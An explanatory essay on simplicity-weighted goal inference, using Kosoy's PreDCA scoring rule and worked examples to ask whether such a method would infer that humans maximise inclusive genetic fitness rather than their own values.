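# Would simplicity-weighted goal inference conclude that humans maximise inclusive genetic fitness?

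## How does simplicity-weighted goal inference decide what someone wants?

Goal inference means working out an agent's goal from its behaviour or its program. Economists attempt it when they infer preferences from purchases, and computer scientists attempt it in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program watches a demonstration and estimates what reward the demonstrator was pursuing. The same behaviour always fits many goals, so every method needs a further principle for choosing between them. Simplicity-weighted methods pick a goal that takes few bits to write down and that the agent achieves much better than chance would explain.

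Humans are an awkward test case because a method that favours short goals might conclude that they want to maximise inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an organism's contribution to the spread of its genes. Natural selection shaped humans by that criterion, and it sounds very short. The things people care about for their own sake (friends, music, fair dealing, a good meal, the welfare of strangers) seem to make a long, untidy list by comparison.

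Few people would agree that they want to maximise their inclusive genetic fitness. *Thou Art Godshatter* points out that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century, that people feel no instinctive revulsion at condoms, and that the brain doesn't check reproductive prospects before allowing sexual pleasure. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* imagines an offer to kill you now and rebuild your atoms into an entity that promotes your genes as effectively as those atoms can. A true fitness maximiser should accept. The essay's author would refuse, but would gladly accept if the entity pursued the author's own considered values.

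A formal method does not rule out a goal just because a person or animal has no concept of it. The method scores behaviour, which can match a maximiser's even when the mind has no idea of the thing maximised. Biologists rely on this notion of as-if maximisation. *Inclusive Fitness as a Measure of Biological Utility* (2022) explains that behavioural ecologists often assume organisms behave as if "striving" to maximise inclusive fitness, which then plays the role of a utility function in rational choice theory. The article goes on to question whether inclusive fitness can really fill that role.

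### Why behaviour alone fits too many goals

An agent alternates between taking actions and receiving observations. Its policy, written π, specifies what it would do after every possible history of actions and observations, including histories that never occur. A woman's policy includes what she would do if her house caught fire, even if it never does, and how she would answer the offer about her atoms. A utility function, U, assigns a number to every possible course of events, with higher numbers for those the agent wants more. Goal inference tries to work out U from π.

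Finding a U that π maximises does not by itself show what an agent wants, because some U always fits. Any π maximises a function that assigns zero to every course of events, since no policy can do better than any other. It also maximises a function that assigns 1 to doing exactly what π prescribes and 0 to anything else. This second kind is a degenerate utility function. It rewards whatever the agent does, and one exists for every agent and for most objects, including a table.

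Even behaviour that seems incoherent can fit a utility function. A commenter on *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, an essay about when purposes describe behaviour better than procedures do, proposed an agent that moves from state A to state B, from B to C, and from C back to A, forever. If each move reveals a preference for the state it leads to, then the agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and no assignment of utilities to the three states can match those preferences. The essay's author replied that a utility function may depend on the whole history instead of the present state. A function of histories that prefers B after A, C after B and A after C fits the agent perfectly. The reply is correct on that definition, but a definition this broad puts little constraint on how an agent behaves.

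Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann drew a pessimistic conclusion from reasoning of this kind, backed by a theorem about flawed planners. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Vanessa Kosoy describes their view as the claim that ascribing a utility function from behaviour alone is essentially impossible. She argues that it is possible, because degenerate utility functions have long descriptions.

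Suppose a shopper picks an apple, then a pomegranate, then a strawberry, then a tomato from a large and varied basket. Her goal could have been to pick exactly those items in that order, or to pick red things. Both goals fit her choices without error, but most people would guess the second, because it is short and four red picks in a row would be unlikely by chance. The formal rule quantifies both of these considerations.

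### The rule

The length of a goal U is its description complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity, K(U), which is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes U. K(U) depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount. No general procedure can compute K(U), so any working system would have to estimate it.

The rule comes from PreDCA, a plan of Kosoy's for an AI that identifies its user, infers that person's utility function and acts to serve it. The AI would infer the goals from the user as he or she was before the AI began to have any influence, so that it gains nothing by changing what the user wants. (The letters stand for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. Kosoy renamed the plan Physicalist Superimitation and later Computational Superimitation, and it remains informal.)

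To judge how well an agent serves a goal, the rule compares the agent's policy with policies drawn at random from a probability distribution ξ, the policy prior. Let U(π) stand for the value that U gives to the world when π controls the agent, and let π′ be a random draw from ξ which takes over the same controls in the same surroundings. Then

Pr[U] ∝ 2^−K(U) / Pr[ U(π′) ≥ U(π) ]

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The numerator halves with every extra bit of description. The denominator is the chance that a random policy does at least as well on U as the agent does. If the agent is poor at U, that chance is close to 1 and U gains nothing; if hardly any random policy could match the agent, the denominator is tiny and the probability of U rises.

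Logarithms turn the division into a subtraction. Define the performance bits b(U) as minus the base-2 logarithm of that chance, so that a one-in-1,024 performance earns 10 bits. The logarithm of Pr[U] is then, apart from a constant that is the same for every goal, the score

S(U) = b(U) − K(U).

The method chooses the goal with the highest score. Each bit of lead over another goal doubles the odds in its favour, so a lead of 20 bits means odds of about a million to one. PreDCA also uses this score to identify the agent, choosing the program with the best goal-adjusted score from the many that could have produced the behaviour.

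The formula partly resembles Bayes's theorem, with 2^−K(U) as the prior probability of a goal. In Bayes's theorem, however, the other factor would be the probability of the behaviour given the goal, which cannot exceed 1, whereas 2^b(U) can be enormous. This factor expresses an assumption that agents tend to be good at getting what they want, and one extra bit of competence offsets one extra bit of complexity. The definitions do not require that weighting. Researchers who have adapted the rule expect to need a different one, which they would tune on simple agents whose goals are already known.

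In a version of the shopper's case with invented numbers, the basket always offers sixteen kinds of produce, four of them red, and ξ makes every sequence of four picks equally likely. Naming one kind out of sixteen takes 4 bits, and naming one colour out of eight takes 3. These figures leave out the small overhead that all the programs share.

| Goal | K(U) | Chance that a random policy does as well | b(U) | S(U) |
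|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything will do | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick red things | 3 | 1 in 256 | 8 | 5 |
| Pick exactly these four, in this order | 16 | 1 in 65,536 | 16 | 0 |

The empty goal has zero length and zero performance. The exact list has the highest possible performance, but its length is equally large, so its net score is also zero. "Pick red things" beats both by 5 bits, or odds of 32 to 1. Its lead grows if she keeps buying red things, because each further red pick adds 2 bits to its performance and nothing to its length, while adding 4 bits to both the performance and the length of the list.

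Her choices need not fit the goal perfectly. Suppose her fourth pick had been a cucumber. Of every 256 random sequences, 13 contain at least three red items out of four, so her picks earn about 4.3 bits. "Pick red things" still scores 1.3 against the list's 0, so the rule counts the cucumber as a mistake rather than part of her goal. Kosoy argues similarly in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that much irrational human behaviour is better explained by limited computing power, error and noise than by what people want, because they recognise it as irrational once they learn of it. Showing that people are bad at maximising fitness therefore does not rule it out as their goal, since a short goal that people serve only fairly well can outscore a long one that they serve better.

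### What the agent competes against

The exact list only tied because the shopper's picks had no pattern finer than redness, so each one had to be written out. A brain is a finite program that keeps producing choices, so its choices don't need to be listed individually. This makes the rule fail when ξ is uniform, meaning that every sequence of actions is equally likely.

The goal "act exactly like this brain" is only a few bits longer than the brain's program, and its length stays the same however long the person lives. If the person has N options at each step, a random policy has one chance in N of matching each choice, so every step adds log2 N bits to the goal's score. Once these bits exceed the goal's length, the score is positive and keeps rising without limit. An ordinary goal gains fewer bits because it leaves some choices open. For example, a person who wants tea is indifferent between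 many ways of walking to the kettle, so random policies that take another route do as well as she does. Given enough time, the goal of copying the brain outscores both fitness and human values, and we learn nothing about what the person wants.

The intended remedy is to weight ξ by simplicity as well, so that a policy whose shortest program has K(π) bits gets a probability of about 2^−K(π). The goal "act exactly like this brain" then gets about K(π) performance bits, since only the brain's own policy satisfies it. Its description also takes about K(π) bits, because it has to contain the policy, so the score is roughly zero. A short goal that the agent serves well can score higher because it gets performance bits without having to include the whole brain in its description, although b(U) is limited by how short a rival policy could be.

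With this choice of ξ, it follows from the definitions that S(U) is also the number of bits saved by describing someone by what they want instead of by what they do. Describing an agent's policy directly takes K(π) bits. Alternatively, one could state a goal, which takes K(U) bits, and then specify which of the policies that do at least as well on that goal is the agent's. This second step takes about K(π) − b(U) bits, because knowing the goal has already narrowed the options by b(U) bits. The total is K(π) − S(U), ignoring the few bits needed to record how well the agent does.

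*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* uses a different definition to reach nearly the same quantity. It defines an agent's telos as the complexity of its behaviour minus the complexity of the simplest utility function that the behaviour maximises. The second complexity includes the bits needed to single out the agent among all the maximisers of that function. Without those bits, a function that is always zero would win, because every behaviour maximises it. On this definition, an AI that does nothing but maximise paperclips would have an immense telos, and a pocket calculator would have almost none. The essay places humans somewhere in between, because even the simplest utility function for a human is not massively shorter than a catalogue of evolved habits. This placement is an informed guess, since the essay gives no figures and requires exact maximisation, which is stricter than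 Kosoy's rule. If it is right, the best human score is modest, which leaves less room for one goal to beat another decisively.

### Charging for beliefs

Before PreDCA, Kosoy proposed a measure called goal-directed intelligence, which addresses a gap in the simpler score. An agent acts on its beliefs as well as its goals, so anyone free to choose the beliefs can make any policy π look ideal for almost any goal by supposing the agent is convinced that the slightest departure from π leads to a terrible outcome. Contrived beliefs can encode a policy just as contrived utility functions can, so they should be penalised too.

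The definition runs as follows. Write ζ for the agent's prior beliefs about its environment, and ζ0 for the Solomonoff prior, a standard reference distribution that gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g when there are some ζ and some U such that every policy π′ whose expected utility under ζ is at least as high as π's satisfies

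K(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ0‖ζ) + K(U) + g.

The term D_KL(ζ0‖ζ), a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far the supposed beliefs are from the reference. Every policy that does as well as the agent must be at least g bits longer than the goal and the beliefs combined. A degenerate U is about as long as π, and π is itself one of these policies, so g is near zero. A high g requires a goal with a short description and performance that only long policies can match.

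Kosoy's first version replaced K with a broader measure that also penalises running time and memory use. She later noticed that the definition makes sense without those penalties, though she regards that version as a toy model.

This definition uses the shortest rival policy, whereas the score uses b(U), the combined probability of all the rivals. Under a simplicity-weighted ξ the two are similar, since short policies hold much of the probability, and goal-directed intelligence is then roughly S(U) minus a penalty for beliefs. That penalty counts against the claim that people pursue fitness but hold beliefs suited to a world without contraceptives.

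In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy presents a successor to this measure and asks whether the inferred utility function would stay stable under small changes in the set-up. She expects that it would for a strongly goal-directed agent but not for an arbitrary system, since there is no canonical way to assign a goal to a rock, for example. She conjectured that if one policy is ideal for two utility functions, the two must be equivalent in a certain local sense. According to a later note on the page, the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions may hold. She also presumes that exact inference is possible only in the limit of unbounded agency. People are some way short of that limit, so fitness and human values could both be among the goals that the method cannot firmly tell apart.

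Kosoy uses "policy" to mean more than a person's outward movements, and speculates that a mature version of the theory would count part of a person's inner mental life as input and output, just as a program's calls to a calculator are part of what the program does. If so, years of thinking about one's children's happiness and never about gene frequencies would count as behaviour when comparing possible goals. This would presumably support the hypothesis that people pursue human values over the hypothesis that they maximise fitness.

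### The contest in one line

An organism spreads its genes by having offspring and by helping relatives, who carry some of the same genes, to have offspring. Inclusive genetic fitness adds the two together, weighting the help by relatedness. A woman's child gets half of its genes from her, and her full sister's child shares on average a quarter with her. If she forgoes one child and thereby enables her sister to raise two extra children, her inclusive fitness stays the same, because two quarters make a half. W. D. Hamilton's formal definition also includes rules to prevent double counting, which make the goal longer to state than this summary. As a candidate for U, inclusive fitness ranks courses of events only by how far this person's genes spread.

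The rival candidate, human values, ranks courses of events by what the person cares about for its own sake. Both candidates face the same policy and the same ξ. Fitness wins when b(fitness) − K(fitness) is greater than b(values) − K(values), which rearranges to

K(values) − K(fitness) > b(values) − b(fitness).

The left side is the number of bits by which fitness is simpler than human values, and the right side is the number of bits by which people are better at serving their values than at serving fitness. The inference favours fitness over human values exactly when the left side exceeds the right.

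Suppose human values take 1,000 bits more to write down than fitness. Fitness then wins unless policies that match the person on values are rarer than policies that match the person on fitness by a factor of at least 2^1000. A factor that large is possible because the shortest program for a human being's conduct presumably runs to far more than 1,000 bits, so the person could score thousands of performance bits on either goal. Choosing between the goals therefore requires an estimate of this difference in rarity, as well as a judgement about which goal is simpler. The person's refusal of the offer about their atoms counts against fitness by however many bits it makes their overall record on fitness easier to match. Scoring by goal-directed intelligence would change the difference in description length, because each goal's total would also include the beliefs that come with it.

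Nobody appears to have published an answer to this exact question. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* provides much of the method but doesn't estimate K or b for any human goal. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* confidently answers no, but bases this on what people would choose and doesn't penalise the alternative for its length. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* compares the description length of human behaviour with that of an unspecified best-fitting utility function, but doesn't consider fitness as a candidate.

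## Is fitness simpler to describe than human values, and by how much?

Comparing verbal definitions is a misleading way to judge whether fitness is simpler than human values. A textbook can define inclusive genetic fitness in a sentence, and nobody has managed that for human values, but the textbook's sentence relies on a reader who already knows what an organism, a gene and a sister are. K(U) is the length of a program that has to include definitions of all these things. The difference K(values) − K(fitness) therefore depends on what each program would contain.

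### Hamilton's definition

To define inclusive fitness, Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, starts from the number of adult offspring an individual produces. He removes whatever is due to the individual's social environment, which leaves the number it would have produced without help or harm from neighbours. He then adds the individual's effects, good and bad, on the reproduction of others, each multiplied by relatedness, which is 1 for a clone, 1/2 for a full sibling, 1/4 for a half-sibling, 1/8 for a cousin, and 0 for anyone whose relationship is negligible. J. B. S. Haldane is said to have joked, before the theory existed, that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins, either of which adds up to a relatedness of 1. Birch and Okasha (2015) call this remark the pithiest expression of the idea.

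Suppose Anna raises three children to adulthood, one of whom would have died without her brother's help. One of her sister's children also reaches adulthood only because Anna helped. For simplicity, assume that helping doesn't reduce the number of children the helper raises. Hamilton's method subtracts the child Anna's brother saved, which leaves two, and adds a half for the child Anna saved, so her inclusive fitness is 2.5. The child her brother saved adds a half to his inclusive fitness.

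Leaving out the help an individual receives prevents double counting. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, consider a gene that makes its carriers give up c children to provide their full siblings with b extra children in total. The gene spreads if b/2 is greater than c. Counting both the help carriers give and the help they get from siblings with the same gene leads to the wrong conclusion that it spreads whenever b is greater than c. With c = 2 and b = 3, the mistaken sum gives a gain of 1 child, but the correct sum gives a loss of half a child, so the gene dies out.

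### What the definition leaves open

Biologists still disagree about the baseline for measuring these effects. Wild and West argue that Hamilton meant to remove only departures from the population average. If everyone gives and receives one child's worth of help, Anna is average and her inclusive fitness is the average family size, 3. Fromhage and Jennions (2018), in *The Strategic Reference Gene*, defend a "folk" definition that removes nothing. It counts all of Anna's children plus the effect of her existence on her relatives' number of children, weighted by relatedness, for a total of 3.5. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* uses a more exact baseline, the absence of any social interactions whose performance varies genetically. A program using that baseline would need information about the genetics of social behaviour across the whole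 population.

Wild and West reject the folk definition as a guide to natural selection because it counts some offspring twice. This objection matters much less for goal inference, which varies one person's policy and holds her surroundings fixed. If the brother helps Anna whatever she does, his help adds the same amount to the score of every policy and doesn't change their ranking. The definitions disagree only when the help she receives depends on what she does, as when people help those who have helped them. The program can also leave out the baseline and add up the children of Anna and all her relatives, weighted by relatedness. That sum would compare Anna with her neighbour poorly, because anyone from a large family scores well, but it ranks Anna's own possible policies exactly as the folk definition does. The dispute over baselines therefore adds almost nothing to the complexity of describing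 fitness.

The program must also specify which genes count. Anna shares nearly all her DNA with every other human being, and *Thou Art Godshatter* puts the overlap with chimpanzees at 95 per cent. If the program simply counted shared genes, a stranger's child would count almost as much as her own. Relatedness instead measures shared variation within a breeding population. If Anna carries a variant that is rare among humans, her sister has about an even chance of carrying it too. The program therefore needs a way to identify the population.

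It also needs a rule for genes whose interests conflict. A segregation distorter, for example, gets into more than half of its carrier's sperm or eggs, so it can spread even while it reduces the number of offspring. Fromhage and Jennions follow the interest of the majority of the genome, which they represent by an imaginary "reference gene" that is rare in the population, follows the ordinary rules of inheritance and hardly ever affects the body. According to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, some biologists apply the term "inclusive fitness" to a trait, a strategy or a lineage rather than an organism. *There is no fitness but fitness, and the lineage is its bearer* (Akçay and Van Cleve, 2016) defines it as ordinary Darwinian fitness averaged over the conditions that members of a gene lineage experience. A program based on this definition would track the success of a lineage in which Anna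 is only one carrier.

Another choice is between absolute and relative spread. Suppose Anna invents a fertiliser that doubles everyone's surviving children, including her own. Her absolute fitness doubles, but her share of the next generation stays the same. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) explains that relative fitness became standard in population genetics partly because a constant absolute fitness above 1 implies endless growth. But a model that uses relative fitness can show a steady population however badly everyone is reproducing. In a forum discussion of *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization*, a commenter pointed out that when population size is constant, relative fitness is just absolute fitness rescaled. Anna's fertiliser changes the population size, so her program has to specify which of the two it uses.

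The answer also depends on how far ahead the program looks. *Individuals' expected genetic contributions to future generations*, a study of song sparrows, suggests that biologists come closest to agreeing that the fittest contribute the most descendants "at some point in the future". The choice of that point can change which organisms rank as fittest. Smith and colleagues describe an organism with a birth rate of 0.2 and a death rate of 0.1 per unit of time, which has two offspring in an average lifetime and a lineage growing at a rate of 0.1. Doubling both rates leaves lifetime offspring at two but doubles the growth rate. They also describe a plant whose seeds can germinate immediately or wait in the soil. In a constant climate, immediate germination is always best. If a drought kills everything that has germinated, a lineage whose seeds all germinate immediately does well until the first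 drought and then goes extinct.

*What is the best fitness measure in wild populations?* reports that biologists have no agreed mathematical definition of fitness for all populations. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* proposes a definition that values each offspring by its expected contribution to the future gene pool. Applying this definition requires a model of the population and of next year's environment. Biologists need such models because they can't observe the distant future. A utility function, however, takes the whole course of events as its input, so its program can calculate fitness from a count at generation 100. Specifying any generation up to about the thousandth takes 10 bits.

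Finally, the program must specify whether genes have to be made of DNA. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* argues that parents probably wouldn't protest that nearly everything of value was lost if their children were to "transition to silicon", and takes this as evidence that people don't fundamentally care about genomes. Alex Turner objected in a comment that inclusive fitness is under-defined. Since no ancestor ever had a silicon child, the history of selection fits a goal that counts only genomes just as well as one that counts the relevant information in any medium. The essay concedes that evolution can't prefer one version to the other.

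Goal inference can use more than the history of selection, because Anna's policy includes what she would do if someone offered her children a silicon body. Each version of fitness is a separate candidate, with its own description length and its own performance bits. If each of five open choices has four possible answers, there are 1,024 versions, and picking out one takes 10 bits. Those bits are recovered if all the versions count as "fitness", because their probabilities add up. If Anna's policy serves all 1,024 equally well, they are together as probable as one version that is 10 bits shorter. The ambiguity therefore adds little to the description length, most of which comes from defining the things that the versions refer to.

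### Finding genes in a physical world

If a course of events consists of particles and their positions, nothing in it is labelled "organism" or "gene", so a program for fitness has to recognise bodies, births and inheritance among the particles. A similar problem arises in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, where Kosoy and Appel develop a theory of agents whose hypotheses can differ even about what a physical state is. The theory needs a special mathematical construction, the bridge transform, to determine which computations the physical universe is running and hence where the agent is.

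DNA makes this somewhat easier, because a chain built from four kinds of unit has a short chemical description. But if we only counted molecules of Anna's DNA, a large tumour would count as a success. Hamilton's measure avoids this problem by counting adult offspring, but it requires a definition of an organism, which is itself contentious. Smith and colleagues point out that when a yeast cell divides, it is a birth if the organism is the cell and growth if the organism is the colony.

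The program also has to find Anna. Describing what is distinctive about her genome would take millions of bits, because unrelated people differ at millions of positions. Giving her location takes far fewer. Once the program has a system of coordinates, it needs about 340 bits to pick out any litre of the observable universe at any second since the Big Bang. From there, the program can trace her children and other relatives.

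The utility function only has to rank results, so the program doesn't need to contain any advice on how to reproduce. *Thou Art Godshatter* argues that an agent trying to maximise fitness without detailed knowledge of what causes reproductive success would fail miserably. That knowledge belongs to the agent's beliefs and planning.

### The case that human values are complex

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky explains how selection on a single criterion could produce creatures with many goals. An animal can't work out that fat eaten in autumn will help it have offspring in summer, so its brain evolved to find fatty food rewarding in itself. Similar rewards evolved for building nests, scaring off competitors, helping siblings, discovering truths, forming alliances and having sex. When human ancestors became able to plan ahead, they planned how to get these rewards, because adding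 planning to the old system was a much smaller change than rebuilding the brain around fitness.

Evolution gave humans what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire". People enjoy chocolate and recordings of Bach whether or not these help them reproduce. If people want each of these for its own sake, a program for human values apparently has to describe each one.

The thousand is a figure of speech, and the essay doesn't estimate a length in bits. For illustration, a thousand desires at 1,000 bits each would take a million bits. A liking for sweet food might take only a few hundred bits if the program already includes the concept of a person. A desire for fair deals might take far more than 1,000, since nobody knows how to write a program that recognises a fair deal. The program also has to specify how Anna trades one desire against another. A thousand desires make 499,500 pairs, so if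 every pair needed even one bit, the trade-offs would add about half a million bits.

This is a good argument that human values aren't as simple as fitness, but a weaker one that they are irreducible, because a short rule can generate a long list, just as a short program can print the endless digits of pi.

### How much can the genome hold?

The genome limits how complex innate human values can be. It has about three billion base pairs, each one of four letters, so writing it out takes at most about six billion bits. Whatever people value innately has to come from the genome and the machinery that reads it. A program could describe innate values by describing how a brain develops, which would take at most about six billion bits for the genome, plus the bits needed to describe cells, chemistry and the womb. It would still need some way of reading the values from the finished brain.

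This limit is too loose to help much on its own. A thousand desires could take a million bits each and still use only a sixth of it. The real figure must be far lower, since much of the genome has no known function and a good deal of the rest builds and runs the body. If, as an illustration, a thousandth of the genome specified what people want, the limit would fall to six million bits. However, genes that shape motivation often do other jobs as well.

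Anna also values things that her genes don't specify, such as particular friends, a religion and the songs she grew up with. These don't have to be added to the list, because the course of events includes Anna's childhood, and a program that contained the innate learning process could work out from it what she came to love. But this function would give a high value to a life in which events had made Anna easy to please.

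### Can a few basic values generate the rest?

People can often predict what a stranger wants, even in a situation that the stranger has never faced. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that they can do this because people derive many of their values from more basic ones. For example, he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten the cousin's health. He therefore rejects the common belief that human values are irreducibly complex.

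His formula for the value V of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ).

Here r(o) is the value that o has in itself, and Impact(o, xᵢ) is how much o changes the expected value from another outcome xᵢ. Suppose Miriam, the woman in his main example, considers flu to be worth −100 and its absence worth 0. She believes that a vaccine would cut her risk of flu from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. Her expected loss falls from 10 to 4, so being vaccinated is worth 6 to her, even though she finds nothing good about the vaccination in itself. (The numbers are invented.)

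The formula makes V much more compact, because the program no longer has to list scorpions, vaccines and every possible catastrophe. But the comparison with fitness is about r, what people value for its own sake, which never included vaccines. The length of r depends on how many values are basic, which de Font-Reaulx doesn't estimate. He mentions freedom of speech, the preservation of the tiger and Liverpool scoring as things that don't obviously share a common denominator. If some of them come from a smaller set of concerns, r is shorter. He considers it empirically implausible that the basic values are just pleasure and pain, a simpler goal that would compete with both candidates.

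Values that start out as means can also become ends. Alex Flint, another commenter on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, describes people who mistakenly believe in early adulthood that they ultimately want money. Over a lifetime, their behaviour changes in ways that bring the belief closer to the truth. Yudkowsky describes the same pattern on an evolutionary scale, where sweetness was a sign of useful calories and people now enjoy it for its own sake. A short list of original drives therefore doesn't guarantee a short list of current values.

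### Describing values by pointing to a brain

A program could avoid listing Anna's values by using the description "whatever the person with this brain cares about for its own sake". This description stays the same length whether she cares about five things or five thousand. The address of her brain takes about 340 bits, and the description of fitness already needs about as many for the address of her body.

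The longest part of the program would be the definition of "cares about for its own sake". Anna's brain contains reflexes, habits, cravings and false beliefs as well as values, and the program has to tell them apart using only her neurons. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who values smoking only because of a false belief that it does little harm. A definition based on actual choices would count smoking among this person's values. Basing it on what the person would choose with accurate beliefs avoids this, but the program then has to specify how to correct beliefs without changing values. Equating valuing with the brain's reward signal would be shorter, but it would describe someone who wants the signal, and most people don't think their children matter only as a source of it.

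The program could instead define valuing by goal inference, so that Anna's values are whichever utility function scores highest for her brain. This rule is short, but using it to argue against fitness is circular, because if the rule returns fitness, the program specifies fitness.

Pointing also brings back the problem of degenerate utility functions. A program that can examine Anna's brain to find out what she values can also examine it to find out what she would do. The utility function "do whatever this brain would do" then requires only an address and a method of simulating brains, which might take thousands of bits rather than the K(π) bits needed to write out her policy. It still gets about K(π) performance bits, so it scores well above both fitness and human values.

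One remedy is to let the policies in ξ point to the brain as well. Anna's policy then has a short description, and b(U) can't be much larger than the length of that description, because ξ gives her policy a correspondingly high probability. Pointing therefore reduces the performance bits as well as the description length of the goal. Supporters of human values can't use it to shorten the goal without also allowing it when they count the performance bits.

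### What cancels, and what depends on the language

Anna cares about her children, her sister and her friends, so a program for her values has to recognise persons, births and family ties, as a program for fitness does. These shared definitions add the same length to both programs, so they cancel out when the lengths are compared. Finding organisms among particles may take many thousands of bits, but it hardly affects which goal is simpler.

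Some concepts are more useful for describing fitness than human values, or the reverse, so they don't cancel when we compare the two descriptions. A description of fitness may need to identify genes and populations, which are of little use in describing the values of a parent who would still love their child if the child were made of silicon. A description of human values needs a richer concept of a person, as someone who can suffer or be treated unfairly, while a description of fitness only needs the concept of someone who can have offspring.

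The difference also depends on the programming language used to define K. By the invariance theorem, K in language A is at most K in language B plus the length of an interpreter for B written in A. Switching languages can therefore change K(values) − K(fitness) by at most the combined length of two interpreters, one for each direction. Some very simple languages have interpreters only a few hundred bits long. A change of that size could reverse a difference of 300 bits but not one of 100,000.

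The theorem leaves the choice of language open. One could invent a language with a single symbol for human values, though its interpreter would have to contain their full description. Turner's comment made a less artificial version of this point, suggesting that complexity is relative to the learning process. Humans ended up with their values, which is evidence that at least one kind of mind forms them easily. Children become attached to people and complain about unfairness long before they could understand relatedness coefficients. If the reference language resembled a human brain, human values might be the simpler goal. But that language would need a very long interpreter, and choosing it would build much of the answer into the method. In a more neutral language, human values lose this advantage unless it comes from a compact structure that the language can also express.

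### An estimate of the difference

No one has published the length of either program, so the figures below are rough estimates. They leave out the shared definitions and the address, and assume a simple, general-purpose programming language.

| Description | Estimated length in bits | Length minus that of fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 500 to 5,000 | 0 |
| Human values, written out | 10,000 to 1,000,000 | 5,000 to 1,000,000 |
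| Human values, by pointing | 1,000 to 50,000 | −4,000 to 50,000 |

The low figure for fitness assumes a program that follows family trees, halves the weight at the appropriate steps and counts descendants at a fixed date. The high figure allows for a definition of genes and populations. For written-out values, the low figure assumes 50 basic desires at 200 bits each, and the high one assumes 1,000 desires at 1,000 bits each. Complicated trade-offs could push the total higher, and the genome has ample capacity to encode them. The figures for pointing are the least certain because they depend almost entirely on the definition of valuing, which nobody has written as a program.

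Fitness is therefore probably simpler than human values, by somewhere between 5,000 and 1,000,000 bits if the program has to write the values out. If the program can point to the values instead, the difference could be much smaller, and human values might be simpler. In the written-out case, Anna's policy has to score at least 5,000 more performance bits on her values than on fitness, and perhaps a million more, for goal inference to favour her values.

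## How is success at a goal turned into bits?

The numbers below are invented, but they show how performance bits, b(U), trade off against description length, K(U), for Anna.

| Goal | K(U) | b(U) | S(U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 2,000 | 50,000 | 48,000 |
| Anna's values | 12,000 | 58,000 | 46,000 |
| Anna's values, served slightly better | 12,000 | 61,000 | 49,000 |

In the first two rows, Anna serves her values better than she serves fitness, by 8,000 bits. The rule still infers fitness, because the description of fitness is 10,000 bits shorter. That leaves fitness ahead by 2,000 bits, which means odds of 2^2000 to 1. If Anna serves her values slightly better, as in the third row, her values win by 1,000 bits, or odds of 2^1000 to 1. Changing one performance figure by about 5 per cent therefore reverses the rule's conclusion, which is nearly certain in both cases.

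Nobody can estimate a person's performance bits that precisely, but Kosoy's plan relies on them both to infer goals and to screen candidates for the AI's user. According to *PreDCA*, a written summary of her talk about the plan, the AI would reject any candidate whose performance bits fall outside the human range.

### Competence that serves both goals

Most of Anna's performance bits probably come from abilities that serve both fitness and her own values. Suppose a random policy takes over her body on her fifteenth birthday. If ξ is uniform, her muscles twitch at random. If ξ favours short programs, a typical policy makes her do something monotonous, such as lie still or kick one leg for ever. Either way, she dies of thirst within days, with no children and little enjoyment. The real Anna beats almost every policy in ξ on both goals just by eating, drinking and staying out of traffic.

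These bits cancel out when we compare the goals. Let A be the event that a random policy keeps Anna alive well into adulthood. If no policy can match her on U without doing so, then

Pr[match on U] = Pr[A] × Pr[match on U, given A].

Taking logarithms splits b(U) into bits for survival and bits for everything else. The survival bits are the same for both goals. If they come to 45,000 in each of the table's first two rows, 5,000 bits remain for fitness and 13,000 for Anna's values, and the difference is still 8,000.

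Much of her other competence cancels in the same way. Speaking a language, earning a living and getting on with the neighbours help her raise children and also help her get what she wants. Raising the children serves both goals directly, since she loves them and they carry her genes. The comparison therefore depends on conduct that serves one goal much more than the other. Practising the violin, giving money to strangers and using contraception probably serve her values more than her fitness. But if Anna sincerely wants to treat her daughter and her stepdaughter alike and keeps giving the daughter more, her behaviour serves her fitness better than her values.

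A person's survival adds bits for fitness only if their fitness depended on it. Suppose Anna's friend Beth had no children and gave her relatives no help. Dying at fifteen would have spread her genes just as well, so nearly every random policy matches her on fitness and she scores almost no performance bits for it. She could still score tens of thousands on her values. Comparing expected fitness instead of actual fitness would weaken this result, because Beth had some chance of having children while she was alive.

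An agent earns few bits for achieving an easy goal, even if it does so perfectly. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues showed this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), using a different measure from Kosoy's. Their simulated agent had to cross a 4 by 10 grid without falling off a cliff, while a wind sometimes pushed it towards the edge. When they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, even an ideal agent seemed less goal-directed towards it, because more policies could reach it. But the agent headed for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares still fitted its behaviour well.

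Anna's values may be a narrower goal in this sense. Many possible lives would give her three surviving children, but fewer would also include the marriage, friends and music she wants. The same life can therefore score more performance bits on the narrower goal. Kosoy's rule then subtracts the bits needed to describe what makes that goal narrower.

### The ceiling set by Anna's own policy

The number of bits assigned to any behaviour depends on ξ. Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that agency can only be measured relative to a reference frame, and here the choice of ξ is part of that frame. *PreDCA* describes ξ only as the set of policies that an agent could hypothetically carry out, and does not specify their probabilities.

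If ξ is weighted by simplicity, Anna's own policy has a probability of about 2^−K(π), and it matches her on every goal. Therefore, apart from a small constant,

b(U) ≤ K(π).

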